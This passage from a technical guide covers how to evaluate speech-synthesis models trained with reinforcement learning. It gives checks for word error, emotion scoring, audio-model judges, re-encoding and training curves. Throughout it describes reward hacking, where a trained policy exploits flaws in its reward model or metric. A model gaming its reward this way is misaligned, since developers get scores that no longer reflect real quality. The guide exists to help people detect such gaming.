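The team therefore capped the WER of each recording at 100%, which raised one Whisper model's correlation with people on individual recordings from 0.32 to 0.82. In TTS, however, a cap would also hide speech that really does run on, so it is safer to report both capped and uncapped WER and listen to the worst utterances. If a second recogniser finds no repetition in the same audio, the repetition is probably the first recogniser's error.

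How the text is prepared for scoring also affects the results. Some recognisers don't produce punctuation, and leaving it in the comparison lowered their accuracy by about ten points. It also changed the ranking of the enhancement systems in 17% to 19% of resampled tests. In the LAION project, one program wrote the instruction to sob in angle brackets, which the scoring code didn't remove. The code treated "sobs" as part of the script and penalised every reading that didn't pronounce it. The team concluded that such instructions made the speech worse, but later traced the result to the brackets.

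An unusually low WER can also be a sign of reward hacking. HPRO's WER is 4.02%, well below the 7.34% for audio rebuilt from the tokens of real recordings, and a plainer delivery could explain part of the gap. Once WER is below that of real speech, a further drop is evidence of improvement only if the speech is still as expressive.

### Give the emotion evaluator broken words

In the role-play study, emotion similarity hardly changed even when the character error rate was 61%. A developer can test for this blind spot before training by comparing scores on pairs of samples with the same voice and emotion, one with real words and one with gibberish. A TTS system can produce the gibberish by reading invented words. *Are These Even Words?* (De Oliveira, Peer and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset of high-quality synthetic gibberish for developing measures that detect implausible sentences. The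 dataset wasn't made for emotion, but it shows that speech can sound clean and contain no meaning.

An emotion score that stays high on angry gibberish may be correct, since the speaker may still sound angry. But it can't be used to detect lost words, so a measure of word accuracy is needed too. If the score falls on gibberish, it depends partly on the words, and a rise during training could come from clearer pronunciation instead of stronger emotion.

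Wording and voice can strongly affect emotion similarity scores. *The False Resonance* (Tsai, Lin et al., 2026) tested whether emotion encoders score a reference recording as more similar to one with the same emotion than to one with a different emotion. Chance accuracy was 50%. When the recording with the different emotion had the same words as the reference and the one with the matching emotion had different words, the original emotion2vec was correct in 3% of cases on one collection of acted speech and 20% on another. Three newer versions of emotion2vec reached only 50% to 53% on the second collection.

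The speaker's voice had a similar but weaker effect. When only the recording with the wrong emotion had the same speaker as the reference, the original emotion2vec was correct in 38% to 44% of cases. A TTS model could therefore score higher on emotion similarity by copying the voice better, without expressing the emotion any better.

The choice of reference recording can affect the gibberish test. If the normal evaluation compares generated speech with a recording of the same sentence, gibberish may score lower just because its words don't match. If the reference contains a different sentence, the score may not change. The test should use the same kind of reference as the real evaluation, or its result won't apply.

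The raw numbers need a baseline too. Tsai and colleagues found that emotion2vec similarities between random pairs of recordings usually fell between 0.92 and 0.98. The encoder turns each recording into a list of numbers, e, and all of these lists point in nearly the same direction. The team corrected for this by subtracting the average list, μ, before comparing:

similarity = (e₁ − μ) · (e₂ − μ) / (‖e₁ − μ‖ ‖e₂ − μ‖).

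The role-play study's similarity of about 0.91 would be unremarkable on the uncorrected scale, though that study may have used an encoder with a different range. Scoring a few hundred random pairs would show what counts as a high value.

### Automatic judges and listeners

Most of these tests used recordings of people. *Toward Human-Aligned Judgement of Speech Emotion Similarity* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, used generated speech. Five annotators compared two synthetic clips with a real reference, chose the one closer in emotion and rated how much closer it was. The table shows how well several evaluators matched the annotators' judgements.

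| Evaluator | Same choice as listeners (%) | Correlation with graded ratings |
|---|---|---|
| emotion2vec similarity | 65.5 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.6 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 3.2 | 0.07 |
| SES-Judge | 75.0 | 0.53 |

The first column covers 635 comparisons in which a majority of annotators preferred one clip. Random guessing would be right half the time, so emotion2vec is useful for averages over many samples but is weak evidence about any single pair.

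Gemini and Qwen3-Omni are audio language models that answer questions about recordings. Each judged every comparison ten times, five times in each order, to reduce the effect of any preference for the first or second clip. Gemini chose the listeners' favourite less often than emotion2vec did, but followed the strength of their preferences slightly better. The difference may arise because Gemini could answer "same", which counted as wrong in the first column. Qwen3-Omni's most frequent answer was "same" in 95% of these comparisons, so its 3% reflects a failure to choose rather than consistently wrong choices.

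SES-Judge is the team's own evaluator, trained on almost 3,000 human comparisons. Some of its advantage comes from training on the same question and rating scale as the test, but the test used different reference recordings, and each comparison included a speech system absent from training. The team plans to try SES-Judge as a reward model, and any system trained that way will need to be tested with a different evaluator.

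Evidence on audio judges is mixed. In WavAlign, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rankings of delivery correlated only weakly with people's. In the LAION project, a Gemini judge recognised non-verbal sounds better than a specialised classifier did. The classifier failed on 26 of 77 kinds of sound even in real human recordings, and Gemini confirmed that 19 of those 26 were present in generated speech. Without the test on real recordings, the team might have concluded that its speech model couldn't make the sounds.

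The project's own reward agreed poorly with a listener's more general preferences. The correlation was only about 0.21 for spoken scenes, and it was negative for non-verbal scenes. The listener was probably another AI model, since Schuhmann says there was no human listening study. If so, the result shows that two automatic judges disagreed, but not which one was closer to human preferences.

For now, an audio language model is best used as one more imperfect evaluator. A developer can test it on real recordings with known emotions, deliberately damaged copies, and pairs of clips presented in both orders, and discard it if it fails.

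### Compare with real recordings

If most generated readings earn a higher reward than good recordings of the same texts, the reward model is probably responding to something other than quality. This happened in the elder-facing study. The recordings should not come from the reward model's training data, because the model may have learned to score those highly, which would hide the problem.

An average score is hard to interpret on its own. *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* (2025) makes this point about voice similarity, where the range of scores differs between models. It describes comparing pairs of one synthetic and one real recording with pairs of real recordings of the same speaker. The synthetic speech is easy to distinguish if some score threshold separates the two groups without error, while the measure can't tell the groups apart if even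 the best threshold is wrong half the time.

The same method works for rewards, but the direction of the difference matters. If generated speech nearly always scores above real speech, that is a warning sign of reward hacking, while lower scores may just mean the generated speech is imperfect. The check can give a false alarm if the recordings are noisy or the speakers unskilled. It also misses a policy that has begun to exploit the reward but doesn't yet score as high as the recordings.

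Several faults can be measured without a learned scorer. These measures include pitch variation, silence, total length and the share of readings that never produce an end-of-sequence token, computed for each saved version of the model. The first three can also be compared with recordings. Changes in either direction matter. Pitch collapsed in the Korean voice, but in the elder-facing study the ratio of the model's pitch variation to the professionals' rose from 1.02 after SFT to 1.18 after GRPO with the fixed reward model. Han and colleagues found that speaker similarity barely changed (0.77 and 0.76) while silence doubled.

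Averages can hide rare failures. If two readings in a hundred last ten times as long as they should, average length rises by only 18%. Counting the readings that fail to stop, and reporting the lengths of the longest and shortest few, would reveal such failures directly. The shortest readings matter because some models stop before finishing the text.

Mouth clicks are harder to find. In LAION's data, real non-verbal sounds had a median length of about 0.18 seconds, and a filter that ignored anything under half a second discarded roughly 96% of them. Clicks are probably even shorter, so a detector with a similar filter would miss almost all of them.

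### Encode the audio again

When a reward model scores speech tokens, a developer also needs to score the finished audio by converting it back into tokens and running the same model on them. A large gap between the two scores suggests that the policy found tokens whose apparent effect disappeared in the later stages, as when DiffRO's quality score went from 2.20 to 3.47.

Converting speech to tokens and back always loses some information, so the gap needs a baseline. Schuhmann scored audio before and after this conversion. The emotion scores correlated at 0.99, but scores for how well non-verbal sounds fitted into the speech correlated at only 0.82. The tokeniser used 12.5 frames per second, which blurs very short sounds. A moderate gap is therefore normal when the reward is for laughs or sighs. A gap that grows during training is a better sign of hacking.

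This check catches exploits that exist only in the tokens. Clicks, long pauses and garbled words are in the audio and usually survive a second encoding, so a reward model that scored them highly the first time will probably do so again.

### Follow the scores through training

Plotting the reward and the held-out measures for each saved version of the model can show when the speech began to deteriorate, which a single test at the end of training can't. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) plots such curves for text models, using a larger reward model in place of human judgement. As training moved the policy further from its starting point, the training reward kept rising, while the score from the larger model rose, levelled off and eventually fell.

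KL divergence gives a fairer comparison of how far policies have moved than the number of training steps, because a run with a weaker penalty or a higher learning rate can move much further in the same number of steps. The divergence should be measured from the model before reward training, not from a more recent version of the policy.

In *The PESQetarian*, de Oliveira and colleagues directly adjusted the waveforms of six noisy recordings over 25,000 steps to raise their scores on a differentiable version of PESQ. The average score on this version reached 4.40, and official PESQ rose from 1.91 to 3.76. But POLQA fell from 3.46 to 2.73, and the other measures of quality and intelligibility also got worse. For some recordings, even official PESQ eventually fell while the differentiable version kept rising, because the optimiser had started to exploit small differences between the two implementations.

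Speech models can also deteriorate late in training. In CosyVoice 2, GRPO went wrong only after about 1,500 steps, so the curves have to cover the whole training run. Two rising curves are weak evidence that training is going well if the held-out measure can't detect the likely fault. WER, for example, would miss a gradual loss of pitch variation. A developer who uses a held-out measure to pick the best version should get the final result from new texts, because the choice favours versions that happened to do well on the old ones.

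### Ask listeners three separate questions

Rating emotion and naturalness separately can reveal trade-offs that a single score would hide. In the RRPO study, for example, DiffRO's speech received higher ratings than SFT's for emotion but slightly lower ratings for naturalness.

Listeners checking the words should transcribe each sample before they see the script, since people understand unclear speech more easily when they know what it should say. In the transcription experiment by de Oliveira and colleagues, each person transcribed three recordings from each condition and marked anything incomprehensible. The design limited how often anyone heard the same sentence. People got only 95.1% of the words right even on clean recordings, so human transcripts, like a recogniser's, need a baseline from real speech.

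People also guess words from context, so names, numbers and other unpredictable words make better test material. In the train sentence, "nine" is more informative than "train" because any other hour would fit equally well.

To evaluate emotion, listeners can compare two samples with a reference and rate the difference, as in Tsai and colleagues' benchmark. In 176 of its 848 test comparisons, no answer (first clip, second clip or same) had a majority among the five annotators, so one or two listeners per sample would not be enough to measure subtle differences.

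Naturalness should be a third question, preferably with the order of the systems hidden and randomised. The 2026 study of PESQ gave each expert 56 pairs, including three for practice and five to check that the expert was paying attention. Such precautions are easy to take, but a small test can still miss rare faults. If one reading in a hundred is garbled, a test of 30 readings has a 26% chance of including any. Listeners should therefore also hear the worst utterances found by the automatic checks, and the ratings of these utterances should be kept separate from those of the random sample.

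### How many words are enough?

Suppose two systems each read the same 100 sentences of 15 words, or 1,500 words in total. The first makes 60 errors, a WER of 4%, and the second makes 75, a WER of 5%. If every error were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 1500 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 1500) ≈ 0.0076,

or 0.76 percentage points. The observed difference is one point, only about 1.3 standard errors. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 2.5 points, so the second system might even be slightly better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level, each system would have to read about 6,700 words.

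Errors are not independent in practice. A slurred phrase or a runaway ending produces several at once, which makes the result less certain than the formula implies. The formula also doesn't account for the two systems reading the same sentences. If both get the same difficult names wrong, those errors cancel out in the comparison.

Paired resampling by utterance accounts for both. The method keeps the two systems' error counts for each sentence together, draws 100 sentences at random with replacement from the original 100, and calculates the difference in WER. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives the 95% confidence interval.

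The distribution of errors across sentences can change the conclusion. Suppose the two systems make the same errors, except that the second makes 15 more. If all 15 are in one runaway sentence, about 37% of the resamples omit that sentence and show no difference. The interval then runs from 0 to about 3 points, and the developer would need many more sentences to find out how often the system produces such sentences.

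If 15 different sentences contain one extra error each, most resamples include between 8 and 22 of these errors. The interval then runs from about 0.5 to 1.5 points, which is good evidence that the second system is worse. The simple formula gives 1.3 standard errors in both cases.

Tsai and colleagues compared their emotion evaluators using paired resampling, with each set of three recordings as the unit. De Oliveira and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for PESQ and their other automatic measures. This related method ranks the differences between two systems on the same recordings.

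Resampling sentences measures only the uncertainty that comes from the choice of sentences. A speech model may also read the same sentence well once and badly the next time, so each system should produce several readings per sentence, and the resampling should keep all readings of a sentence together. Training is also random, so even with 100,000 words per system, a difference between two models that were each trained once could come from their random seeds rather than their rewards. Telling these apart requires repeating the training for each reward with different seeds.
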